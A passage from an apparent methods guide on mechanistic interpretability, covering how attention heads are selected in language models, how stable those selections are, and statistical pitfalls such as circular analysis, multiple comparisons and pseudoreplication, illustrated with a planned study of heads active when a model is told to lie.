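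In the tutorial, forcing the ten highest-scoring heads to attend to the start of the text made Gemma much worse at repeating digits and somewhat worse at repeating a list of random words. It had very little effect on a passage with a repeated sentence or on a list of countries and capitals. This was an exploratory exercise with a handful of inputs, but it shows the danger of localising on artificial text and recording on natural text, because a head can score highly on digits and contribute little when the model reads sentences.

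The score also misses heads that behave like induction heads only on natural prompts. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), several heads in GPT-J attend to the answers in a series of worked examples, much as an induction head would, but do not do so on repeated random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) deals with this gap by defining induction heads by their narrow copying behaviour alone, then arguing separately that they do something broader. A two-condition study can likewise define the heads by their score, then test the hypothesis that they have a broader role in the recording condition.

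Attention weights don't measure what a head writes to the residual stream, which may be almost nothing even when the head attends to exactly the right token.

### Similarity to a concept vector

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, score heads by what they write. One of their methods starts with prompts that involve a concept and prompts that don't. The researcher averages the residual stream over each set, at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts:

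v = mean of r(p) over concept prompts − mean of r(p) over other prompts

The result v is the concept vector. For each head, the researcher then computes the cosine similarity between the head's output a and v on every concept prompt, and averages:

cos(a, v) = (a · v) / (|a| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The K heads with the highest averages make up the list. The same scoring works with a v from another source. Su and colleagues took v from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into separate features, each with its own direction. They did this for four concepts in a version of Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads. For each concept, five heads scored clearly higher than the rest, so they set K to 5. The scoring needs only one run per prompt, however many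 heads the model has.

Cosine similarity does not depend on the size of a head's output. Suppose v is (1, 0), head 1 outputs (0.1, 0) and head 2 outputs (8, 6). Head 1 scores 1 and head 2 scores 0.8, although head 2 moves the residual stream 80 times as far in the direction of v. Ranking by the dot product with v would reverse the order. Selecting only the highest-scoring heads also leaves out those with strongly negative scores, which might be suppressing the concept.

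The selection depends heavily on v. Su and colleagues typically take it from the last token in the final layer, although they note that it may be necessary to try several layers and tokens. Heads in early layers may write information in a form that later layers convert, and these heads will not match a vector from the final layer even if the concept depends on them. When no contrasting prompts are available, Su and colleagues drop the second term. Their vector for reasoning came from 100 school mathematics questions with nothing subtracted, so it presumably also contains whatever else those questions share, such as being questions in English.

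### Patching and ablating each head

The remaining approach is to change each head in turn and measure the effect on the output. Yin and Steinhardt use it to find function-vector heads, which carry information about what task a series of worked examples demonstrates. Models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will probably answer "dirty". The scoring works as follows:

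1. Run the model on many intact antonym prompts and average the head's activation, giving ā.
2. Break the connection between questions and answers by shuffling the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrate a task.
3. Run the broken prompt and note the probability of the correct answer, y.
4. Run it again with the head's activation set to ā, and note the probability of y again.

The score is the difference:

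score(head) = P(y | broken prompt, head := ā) − P(y | broken prompt)

If the probability of "dirty" rises from 0.02 to 0.12, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's score over 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks. In a model with 1,024 heads, this takes almost 3.8 million patched runs. Many researchers therefore use a quicker approximation, which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the activation. This can score every component from a few runs, but is unreliable when the output doesn't change in proportion to the activation.

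Only heads whose activation differs between the intact and the broken prompts can score highly. Shuffling the answers keeps the same words and layout, so heads that process the layout will score close to zero even if they are necessary.

Changing one head at a time also misses heads that can substitute for each other. In the Penzai tutorial, slightly weakening any one of the candidate induction heads barely affected Gemma's ability to repeat digits. Four of these heads together were enough for the task. Gemma failed when all four were off, and switching any one back on restored the ability. A researcher who scored these heads individually in the intact model would conclude that none of them mattered. The researcher can guard against this by also turning off all the candidates and scoring each one by how much of the ability it restores when switched back on.

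### Different scores, different heads

Yin and Steinhardt computed the induction score and the function-vector score for every head in twelve models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had proposed each type of head as the explanation for in-context learning. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

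In four of the twelve models, the top 2% is three heads or fewer, so a lack of overlap between the function-vector and induction lists is weak evidence that the two kinds of head are distinct. The larger models are more informative. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two scores are correlated. In a model with 1,024 heads, those percentiles correspond to ranks of roughly 50 to 100, but a top-2% list stops at about rank 20. The lists can therefore be nearly separate even though the scores partly agree.

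The correlation between heads' induction and function-vector scores had misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, models got worse at learning tasks from examples. When they spared the heads that were also in the top 2% for function vectors, the damage in models above a billion parameters was about the same as from ablating random heads. Induction heads mattered more for a different measure that earlier work had also called in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. So which heads count as "the heads for in-context learning" depends on which of these behaviours the researcher means.

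Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared heads that affect the answer with heads that represent the task consistently. They wrote 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of seven relations (such as antonyms and cause and effect) and three formats. The formats were open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They scored each head by patching, averaged over all the formats, and separately by representational similarity analysis. For the second score, they computed the cosine similarity between a head's outputs on every pair of prompts, then correlated these values with a variable that is 1 if both prompts involve the same relation and 0 otherwise. A head gets a high second score if, for example, its output on "antonym, multiple choice" resembles its output on "antonym, French" more than its output on "synonym, multiple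 choice".

The top five heads by patching and the top five by similarity had no members in common in any of the four models tested. This is less striking than it sounds. If a model has N heads and two unrelated criteria each pick K, the lists will share K²/N heads on average, which for five heads out of 1,024 is 0.02. Longer lists give a better picture:

| Model | Heads in model | Shared in top 20 (chance) | Shared in top 50 (chance) | Shared in top 100 (chance) |
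|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

In every model, the lists of 100 heads overlap about three to seven times as much as expected by chance. As with induction and function-vector heads, the criteria produce partly overlapping sets of candidates but rank different heads at the top. Because most studies use short lists, the differences at the top matter more in practice than the broader overlap.

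The selection method affects the result when the prompt format changes between conditions. Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the selected heads on antonym prompts and added the result to Llama-3.1-70B's residual stream while it processed a new word, "salty". When the antonym prompts were multiple-choice, the vector from patching-selected heads had its largest effect on the opening bracket that starts a multiple-choice answer, raising its probability by 53 percentage points. The vector from similarity-selected heads had its largest effect on "sweet", raising it by 35 points. When the prompts were open questions in English, patching-selected heads raised "sweet" by 56 points and similarity-selected heads raised it by 49.

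A researcher who plans to ablate heads in the recording condition would therefore do better with a patching score. Similarity scores suit a study of what the heads represent across formats, though the model may not rely on those heads. Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent all seven relations at once, so their score could miss a head that handles only antonyms.

### Controls, tokens, units and cut-offs

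Even with a single score, the list of selected components depends on details that papers often mention only briefly. The control inputs matter most. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) made control inputs for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to its input, increasing the amount in steps from 0.01 to 5. The components they found changed with the noise level and were most variable at around 0.2. The choice of noise level determines whether the search is for components that respond to slight changes or to drastic ones.

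The format of the target inputs also affects which heads are selected. Opiełka and colleagues used patching to find the top ten heads in Llama-3.1-70B separately for each of three formats. Three heads were in all three lists, and six of the ten multiple-choice heads were in neither of the other two lists.

A component produces an activation at every token, so the researcher has to reduce these to one number per input. If a head outputs 6 at the verb of a twelve-token sentence and 0 everywhere else, the last token gives 0, the mean over tokens gives 0.5 and the maximum gives 6. Researchers often use the last token because the model predicts the next word from it, but this misses heads that activate only at earlier tokens and whose output is then used by other heads. The maximum detects these heads, but it also tends to be higher for longer inputs because they have more tokens at which a high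 value could occur.

The unit of analysis can determine whether an effect is detectable. In LLaMA-2-7B, each head outputs 128 numbers. Suppose that 100 of these are each a fifth of a standard deviation higher on sentences than on non-words, and that their noise is independent. With 240 inputs of each kind, each number has an expected t of about 2.2, which is too low for the top 1% even if every other unit were pure noise. The sum of the 100 numbers has an expected t of about 22. A localiser that ranks single units could therefore miss this head, while one that scores whole heads would rank it near the top if the researcher combined the numbers in a way that preserved the difference. Using the length of the output vector could lose most of it.

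Su and colleagues saw a sharp gap in scores after the fifth head, which makes the cut-off easy to choose, but other sets of scores may not have one. If scores decline smoothly, a cut-off after the twelfth head, for example, separates it from a thirteenth with nearly the same score, and a slightly different sample would swap the two.

### Measuring overlap between selections

To find out how much a list depends on the sample, a researcher can repeat the selection and compare the results. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both lists divided by the number in either:

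J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of twelve heads that share eight contain sixteen different heads, so their Jaccard index is J = 8/16 = 0.5. Duncan and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, which for the same two lists is D = 2 × 8 / (12 + 12) = 0.67. Overlap scores from papers that use different measures are comparable only after one is converted to the other with J = D/(2 − D).

Measures of overlap between two lists, such as the Jaccard index, depend on how long the lists are. Two random lists of twelve from 1,024 heads share 0.14 heads on average, and the probability that they share two or more is under 1%. Two random lists of 512 share half their members on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.33. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of any amount of overlap, but it is exact only if every head is equally likely to be selected. If a score nearly always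 favours the middle layers, two lists will overlap more than the distribution predicts, for reasons unrelated to the function being studied. Drawing the random lists from the same layers as the selected heads gives a fairer baseline.

### How stable selections are

The overlap between Duncan and colleagues' two scans of each person, converted to Jaccard values, falls from roughly 0.47 with the most lenient threshold to 0.12 with the strictest. The single most active voxel also moved between the scans, by 7.4 millimetres on average for words and 8.3 for objects, and in 12 of the 45 people it moved by more than 12 millimetres for each. Taking only the active voxels connected to the most active one gave an overlap of at most 0.50 for words and 0.45 for objects.

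Stricter thresholds left active patches that were smaller and farther apart between the two scans. Duncan and colleagues had expected such thresholds to select the most selective voxels, which should also have been the most stable. They found no sign that practice had changed people's responses in the second scan. They suspected that too little data was part of the cause, since researchers who map the early visual areas often collect about ten times as much and appear to get much more consistent maps. A lenient threshold also has a drawback, because it lets in voxels that are barely selective.

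Méloux and colleagues carried out a similar exercise on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using standard tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. They selected edges, the connections between components, and called the resulting set a circuit. These are the mean Jaccard values, averaged over models and tasks:

| What changed between selections | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
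| Inputs resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Resampling the same data changed the circuit more than using new data did, probably in part because the resamples contained too few distinct inputs. The resampling method, the bootstrap, draws as many inputs as the dataset contains but allows repeats, so each resample leaves out about 37% of the inputs and behaves like a smaller dataset.

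Changing the settings of the method had much larger effects. On a task about completing a year with a later one, the circuit found with one group of settings had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which corresponds to three shared edges. Some of this low overlap is due to size. One circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained all of the smaller. Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with errors on 20% and 19% of inputs, so a researcher could not have chosen between them by testing how well they worked. On a task about identifying people in a story, the index fell to 0.071, but both circuits failed to reproduce the full model's behaviour, disagreeing with it on 69% of inputs, so there was little reason to expect them to match each other.

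The instability comes partly from the network and partly from the scoring. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small and found that the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often around half its mean, so an edge can matter much more for one sentence than for another. The usual gradient approximation increased the relative variation, often raising the standard deviation above the mean. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a more careful approximation. Across four samples of 1,000 inputs, its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the older method.

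Better scoring did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues identified circuits for 1,000 individual prompts on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found that the prompt templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. This seems to conflict with the value of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues reported for paraphrased prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement task. Averaging over templates can also hide differences between them, because it produces one list of components even if no single prompt uses them all.

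The recording condition usually involves new wording, which can seriously confound a two-condition study. If the lying prompts use a template that the localising prompts did not, the heads might become inactive because of the template rather than the lie. A researcher can reduce this risk by writing the localising prompts in several templates, including the one planned for the recording, and selecting heads separately on each. Heads that appear in most of the resulting lists are safer choices than heads with a high average score across templates.

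The same check applies when the recording condition is a different version of the model. Su and colleagues found that the heads for their four concepts stayed in the same places before and after the final training that turns a base model into an assistant. Heads change more over the whole of training. Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads start with high induction scores and later become function-vector heads, so heads selected at an early checkpoint may do something else by the end of training.

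Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Their own average was 0.56. The threshold is strict for a list of twelve heads, because two lists that share ten score only 0.71, so a typical pair of resamples would have to agree on eleven. The index also gives the same weight to swapping the twelfth head for the thirteenth as to losing the first. Reporting how often each head appears across the resamples is more useful, since it separates the consistently selected heads from the borderline ones.

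### What to write down before recording

Duncan and colleagues asked authors to report at least how much localiser data they had collected and exactly how they had defined the region, including any anatomical limits, which papers often left unclear. The equivalent for a language model is short enough to write out in full. For the study of lying, it might look like this:

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
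| Model | exact version and numerical precision |
| Target inputs | 400 questions with a document containing the answer, in five templates |
| Control inputs | the same questions with an irrelevant document |
| Candidates | all 1,024 attention heads, no layers excluded |
| Token | last token of the prompt |
| Score | fall in the probability of the correct answer when the head's activation comes from the control run |
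| Cut-off | the twelve highest, if each is in the top twelve in at least 80 of 100 resamples |
| Alternatives tried | mean over tokens; six and 24 heads |
| Result | layer, number, score and resampling frequency of each head |

The row for alternatives is the easiest to forget. If a researcher tried five cut-offs and kept the one with the tidiest list, the result is less certain than the table would suggest without that row. Méloux and colleagues ask for disclosure when a finding appears only under particular settings. Saving the scores of all 1,024 heads is also useful, because choosing suitable comparison heads later requires knowing which ones the localiser rejected and by how much.

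The final entry is a prediction of the result in the recording condition, including its direction. For example, the researcher might predict that the twelve heads will respond more to a relevant document than to an irrelevant one when the model is lying, and that this difference will be at least half as large as when the model is honest. Without a prediction, the researcher could present a rise, a fall or no change as a finding after seeing the recordings.

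## Keeping selection separate from measurement

Selecting components by an effect and then reporting that effect from the same data is a form of circular analysis, also called double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, argued that using one dataset for both steps distorts estimates and invalidates significance tests, unless the selection criterion and the reported result would be statistically independent if there were no real effect.

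Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not think all 57 were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result, and the distortion may be small.

### Sampling error in a network without noise

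The researcher wants to know how a head behaves on all prompts of a certain kind but has run only some of them, so the head's score on those prompts is an estimate. This is true even though a network has no scanner noise and repeats its activations when given the same prompt.

For each question in the fact-lookup example, the researcher could subtract a head's activation with an irrelevant document from its activation with a relevant one. If this difference has a standard deviation of s across questions, its average over n questions has a standard error of s/√n. With s = 2 and 100 questions, the standard error is 0.2. A head whose true average difference is zero will then average above 0.2 in about one sample in six. Rerunning the same 100 questions gives the same average to several decimal places, so it is not an independent replication and does not reduce the error.

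Suppose that none of the 1,024 heads in a model responds to the document, and that the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. On average, the best head will score about 3.2 standard errors above zero, the tenth best about 2.3, and the top ten as a group about 2.7. With a standard error of 0.2, the expected average score of the top ten is 0.53 on the prompts used to select them and zero on fresh prompts.

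A significance test on the original prompts would not reveal the problem. Averaging ten heads with independent errors reduces the standard error to 0.32 times that of one head, so the average would be more than eight of its own standard errors above zero.

The inflation, measured in standard errors, depends on the share of candidates the researcher keeps. The top 1% of any long list averages about 2.7 standard errors, while the top twelve of LLaMA-3-8B's 131,072 residual-stream units would average about 4.0. Running more prompts shrinks the standard error but does not change these figures. Heads are run on the same prompts, so their errors are not independent. An odd question that raises every head's activation equally gives no head an advantage, and the inflation is then smaller than the calculation suggests.

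Circular analysis can also produce effects that the researcher did not select for. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a patch of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, then compared A with B on the same data. The comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, when about five were expected by chance. The selection found the right patch, but voxels at its edge were more likely to be included if noise had raised their response to A, which biased the comparison with B.

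They expected less distortion from a compact patch like this than from voxels scattered across the brain, because requiring the voxels to touch limits how closely a selection can follow the noise. Selected attention heads don't have to be adjacent, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

### How much of an effect survives

Usually some heads do respond, and the question is how far their scores will fall on fresh prompts. Suppose the true effects of all heads follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Then for a head with a selected score of x,

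expected fresh score = x × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between heads. If no head has a true effect, τ² is zero and so is the expected fresh score. If the errors are negligible, the fraction is close to 1 and the expected fresh score is close to the measured one. The formula applies to both selected and unselected heads because the selection used only the measured scores, so once a head's x is known, whether it was selected adds no information about its true effect.

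Here is what happens to the ten best of 1,024 heads if τ = 0.3 and each head's difference has a standard deviation of 2 across questions:

| Questions | σ | Fraction that survives | Average score when selected | Expected score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Using more questions to select heads lowers the selected heads' score on those questions. It raises their score on fresh questions, because the list then includes more heads with large true effects. A study that selected heads with 25 questions and reported their score on those same questions would therefore report the highest score for the worst set of heads.

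The researcher can estimate the fraction from the localiser alone. The variance of the scores across heads estimates τ² + σ², and the spread across questions gives σ². In the second row, the scores would have a variance of about 0.13, of which 0.04 is error, leaving 0.09 for τ². As a shortcut, the researcher can score every head on each half of the prompts and correlate the two sets of scores. If the assumptions hold, the correlation equals the surviving fraction for lists chosen on one half.

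Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranked the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small separately on two sets of 100 sequences. The model had to complete a repeated sequence of four common words, and a head's score was the fall in the log-probability of the correct word when Huang ablated that head. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. If the scores themselves correlate about as well, the best heads' scores would fall by only a few percent on fresh sequences. However, all 200 sequences had the same format, so the high correlation does not show that the ranking would hold if the wording changed.

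Real effects are rarely normally distributed. If most heads do nothing and a few do a lot, the formula shrinks the few large scores too much and the middling ones too little. The formula is better for planning how many prompts to run than for replacing a second measurement of the heads.

The same arithmetic applies whenever people choose the best of many noisy measurements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses it to analyze the choice between proposed changes to a model, and connects it to the equation breeders use to predict how much of a selected animal's advantage its offspring will inherit. The paper also shows that a fixed cut-off inflates scores. In its example, a harmful change has a true effect one standard error below zero, and developers accept it only if its measured effect is positive. When they accept it, the measured effect exceeds the true one by 1.53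 standard errors on average, so the change looks mildly helpful. Selecting heads with a cut-off inflates their measured scores in the same way.

### Ways to separate the two stages

The simplest remedy is to select the component on one set of prompts and measure it on another. How well this works depends on how the second set differs from the first.

| What is new in the measurement | What it protects against | What can still mislead |
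|---|---|---|
| Questions | heads that scored well on particular questions by chance | heads that respond only to the wording or topics used |
| Templates | heads that respond to one way of phrasing the prompt | heads that respond only to the topics used |
| Topics | heads that respond to, say, place names and not to looking things up | features that all the prompts share |
| Condition, with new questions | errors from the localiser carrying over into the recording | a fall in score that is only shrinkage |

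The shrinkage in the last row can be large. Heads that scored 0.96 on the honest prompts used to select them and 0.66 on lying prompts may do no better on fresh honest prompts, as the middle row of the earlier table shows, so the recording needs to include those too. None of the choices in the table removes nuisance features that vary with the target in both conditions.

A new condition that reuses the old questions does not provide an independent sample. A head that happens to respond strongly to questions about rivers will do so whether the model is honest or lying, so an error in the localiser can reappear in the recording. Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise keeping dependent measurements in the same set. Consecutive brain images from one run should therefore stay together, because noise persists from one to the next. Similarly, all versions of a question, including its paraphrases and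 its honest and lying forms, belong in the same set.

Researchers must split the data before they select components. In another demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people who judged either whether an object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the task and the category of object with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers, because they had selected voxels whose noise agreed by chance between the two halves. When they kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy on the real scans fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the category. A researcher makes the same mistake by selecting attention heads using all the prompts, then training a probe on half of the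 prompts and testing it on the other half.

Sometimes there are too few items to set half aside. AlKhamissi and colleagues, for instance, had only ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories for their theory-of-mind localiser. Cross-fitting uses every item for both purposes without using any item for both at once:

1. Divide the items into groups, for example five groups with two stories of each kind.
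2. Leave out one group and select heads on the other four.
3. Measure those heads on the group left out.
4. Repeat until every group has been the one left out, then average the five measurements.

Each round must include its own selection, so the list of heads may change between rounds. The average measures how well the selection procedure works, not how one particular list behaves. The five measurements aren't independent, since any two rounds use mostly the same stories for selection. When new prompts are easy to write, a single split is simpler and produces one list.

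Prompts are no longer fresh once the researcher has used them to make a choice. If the researcher measures ten heads and reports only the three that did best, the same prompts have been used for both selection and measurement. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards, which rank AI models by their scores. Even when no model has seen the test tasks, models reach the top through a mixture of ability and luck, so their scores are too high on average.

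### Orthogonal contrasts that are still biased

Friston and Henson avoided splitting the data by selecting on one contrast and testing another that is orthogonal to it. For example, a researcher might select heads with a high total response to honest and lying prompts (weights 1, 1), then test whether the two responses differ (weights 1, −1). Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that orthogonal contrasts are not enough if the design is unbalanced.

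Suppose there are 400 honest prompts and 100 lying prompts, and every head's activation has a standard deviation of 2 within each set. The standard error is then 0.1 for the honest average and 0.2 for the lying average. If no head responds to either set, the ten heads with the highest sum of the two averages will mostly have large positive errors on the lying prompts, where errors tend to be larger. For the best ten of 1,024 heads, the expected averages are 0.12 on honest prompts and 0.48 on lying prompts. These heads seem to respond more when the model lies, even though the contrasts are orthogonal and there is no real effect.

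If the errors are independent and equally variable from prompt to prompt, the correct condition is

c_selectionᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0

where c_selection and c_test are the two sets of weights and X is the design matrix, which records the condition of each prompt. In this two-condition case, it amounts to dividing each product of weights by the number of prompts before adding. With 400 and 100 prompts, the sum is 1/400 − 1/100 = −0.0075, so the test is biased against the honest condition. With equal numbers, it is zero.

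Equal numbers of prompts won't help if activations vary more in one condition than the other. If the standard deviation is twice as large on lying prompts, the researcher needs four times as many of them to make the two averages equally precise. Selecting heads that show an effect in either direction is also unsafe, because each selected head will appear to respond strongly one way or the other, even if the positive and negative errors cancel in the average. Kriegeskorte and colleagues say the researcher must show that selection and test are independent. With a language model, running new prompts is usually less work than showing this.

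### Tests against chance

A test against chance compares the result with what the same analysis produces when the effect of interest is absent. Researchers can remove the effect in several ways, each of which tests a different explanation.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the result depends on the difference between targets and controls. In the lookup example, the researcher swaps the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" for about half of the questions, chosen at random, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. If the list of heads is already fixed and the prompts are fresh, only the measurement needs repeating. If selection and measurement used the same prompts, the researcher must also repeat the selection for every shuffle. The test is then valid because selection inflates the shuffled results as it does the real one, but the reported size of the effect is still too large.

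Comparing the selected heads with random sets of heads tests whether they differ from others in the model. Huang selected the five heads with the largest ablation effects on one half of the sequences and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads in 1,000 random sets of five. No random set had as large an average effect as the selected set, and neither did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. Huang had already scored every head, so these comparisons required no further runs.

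Fresh data confirmed that the selected heads mattered for copying, but did not confirm the natural interpretation that they were specific to it. To test specificity, Huang subtracted each head's effect on an arithmetic task from its effect on copying and compared the result with that of random sets of heads. The p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance.

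### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that removes everything the network has learned. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons found voxels that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The paper reports similar results from language models with random weights.

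The test works as follows. The researcher calculates a statistic T for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe. The next step is to build B networks with the same architecture and random weights and run the whole analysis on each. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level for any number of random networks, B. It also means p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

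In a two-condition study, running the whole analysis on random networks includes selecting the heads again in each one, because a head's position does not identify it in a network with different weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early transformer. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones on any layer. In the second, which was to label parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. In the third, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random networks for this task kept the trained model's embeddings, the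 lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

The trained BERT may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. Different words give different activations even in a random network, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. The probe's performance on the random networks measures how much it can achieve this way, and only the further gain on the trained network needs another explanation.

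Randomising different parts of the model isolates different sources of that lead. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the layers, as in the Pythia test, separates what the layers contribute from what the tokens already contain. Randomising one block tests whether the result depends on that block. A partly trained checkpoint is a much stricter comparison, since it has learned a lot but perhaps not the ability in question.

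*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls ruling out such artifacts "a low bar". Beating a fully random network shows that training made a difference, but training affects almost everything. A head that has learned to detect the word "falsely" will respond to instructions to lie much more than a random head would, even if it plays no part in looking up the truth. The test is also too easy when T depends on the model's answers, because a random network can't answer questions.

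Fresh prompts and random networks cannot be used to distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. In the paper's smallest example, a system copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either component reproduces the output on every input when the other is fixed at 0. A selection that returns only A will therefore pass tests on any number of new inputs. Setting B to 1 while the input is 0 reveals the omission, because the output becomes 1 while an explanation based on A alone predicts 0.

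### Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher who tests 1,024 heads at the 5% level should expect about 51 to pass by chance. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the level by the number of tests:

| What is tested | Level for each test | Standard errors above zero needed (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads | 0.00005 | 3.9 |
| Ten preselected heads, separately | 0.005 | 2.6 |
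| The average of the ten | 0.05 | 1.6 |

This is the gain in power from a separate localiser. The lower two rows apply only to fresh prompts. On the prompts used to select the heads, the number of tests is still 1,024, however many the researcher reports. Recording ten heads at three token positions makes 30 tests.

Bonferroni's method is stricter than necessary when heads behave alike. An alternative that accounts for correlation between heads is to shuffle the labels many times and record the highest score among all the heads each time. A head is significant if its score with the original labels beats 95% of those maximum scores. By contrast, calculating a separate p-value for each head requires enough shuffles for p to reach the corrected level. With 100 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.0099, so no head can pass at 0.005. That level needs at least 199 shuffles, and testing all 1,024 heads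 would need more than 20,000.

Correction controls how many heads pass by chance, but it does not remove the inflation from the scores of those that pass. In the simulation of conditions A to D, the estimates were still biased even though the voxel selection was fully corrected.

### Counting templates, not prompts

All these calculations need the number of independent cases, which may be much smaller than the number of prompts. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the error of treating related observations, such as several measurements from the same animal, as independent. Lazic found this error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

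*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) shows how counting repeated measurements as independent cases lowers the threshold for significance. With ten participants, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. If each participant contributes two measurements and the researcher counts them as 20 independent cases, 0.44 is enough.

Prompts written from the same template are related in much the same way. Suppose a head's average difference varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.5, and between questions within a template with a standard deviation of 2. With T templates and m different questions in each,

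σ² = 0.5²/T + 2²/(T × m)

Here are three ways to write 400 prompts:

| Templates | Questions in each | Standard error if templates are ignored | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

With five templates, the standard error cannot fall below 0.22, however many questions the researcher adds. A head that happens to suit those templates will also score well on new questions that use them, so the two halves of the data need different templates as well as different questions.

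The simplest analysis averages the prompts within each template and treats each average as one case. Five templates then give five cases, and a two-sided t-test requires a t of 2.78, compared with 1.97 for 400 independent prompts. A shuffle test must swap the labels for a whole template at a time. Five templates allow only 32 combinations of swaps, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, which would not be significant after correction for even two heads. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate both levels of variation together, but warn that these are easy to misuse.

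Whether templates are the right unit depends on the claim. If a company always gives its model the same instruction, and the researcher only wants to know how the heads behave under it, the instruction's wording is part of the condition and the questions are the independent cases. To support a claim about lying in general, the researcher needs to test many ways of telling a model to lie.

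## Recording in the second condition and choosing comparisons

A researcher with a fixed list of heads still has to decide what to measure in them and what to compare the measurements with. A head can appear active by one measure but not by another, and a high reading on lying prompts means little until the researcher knows how other heads behave on the same prompts.

### What to record from a head

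For each token in the prompt, an attention head has a value vector, the list of numbers it can copy from that token. If w₁ to wₜ are the head's attention weights at token t and v₁ to vₜ are the value vectors, then

output at t = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ

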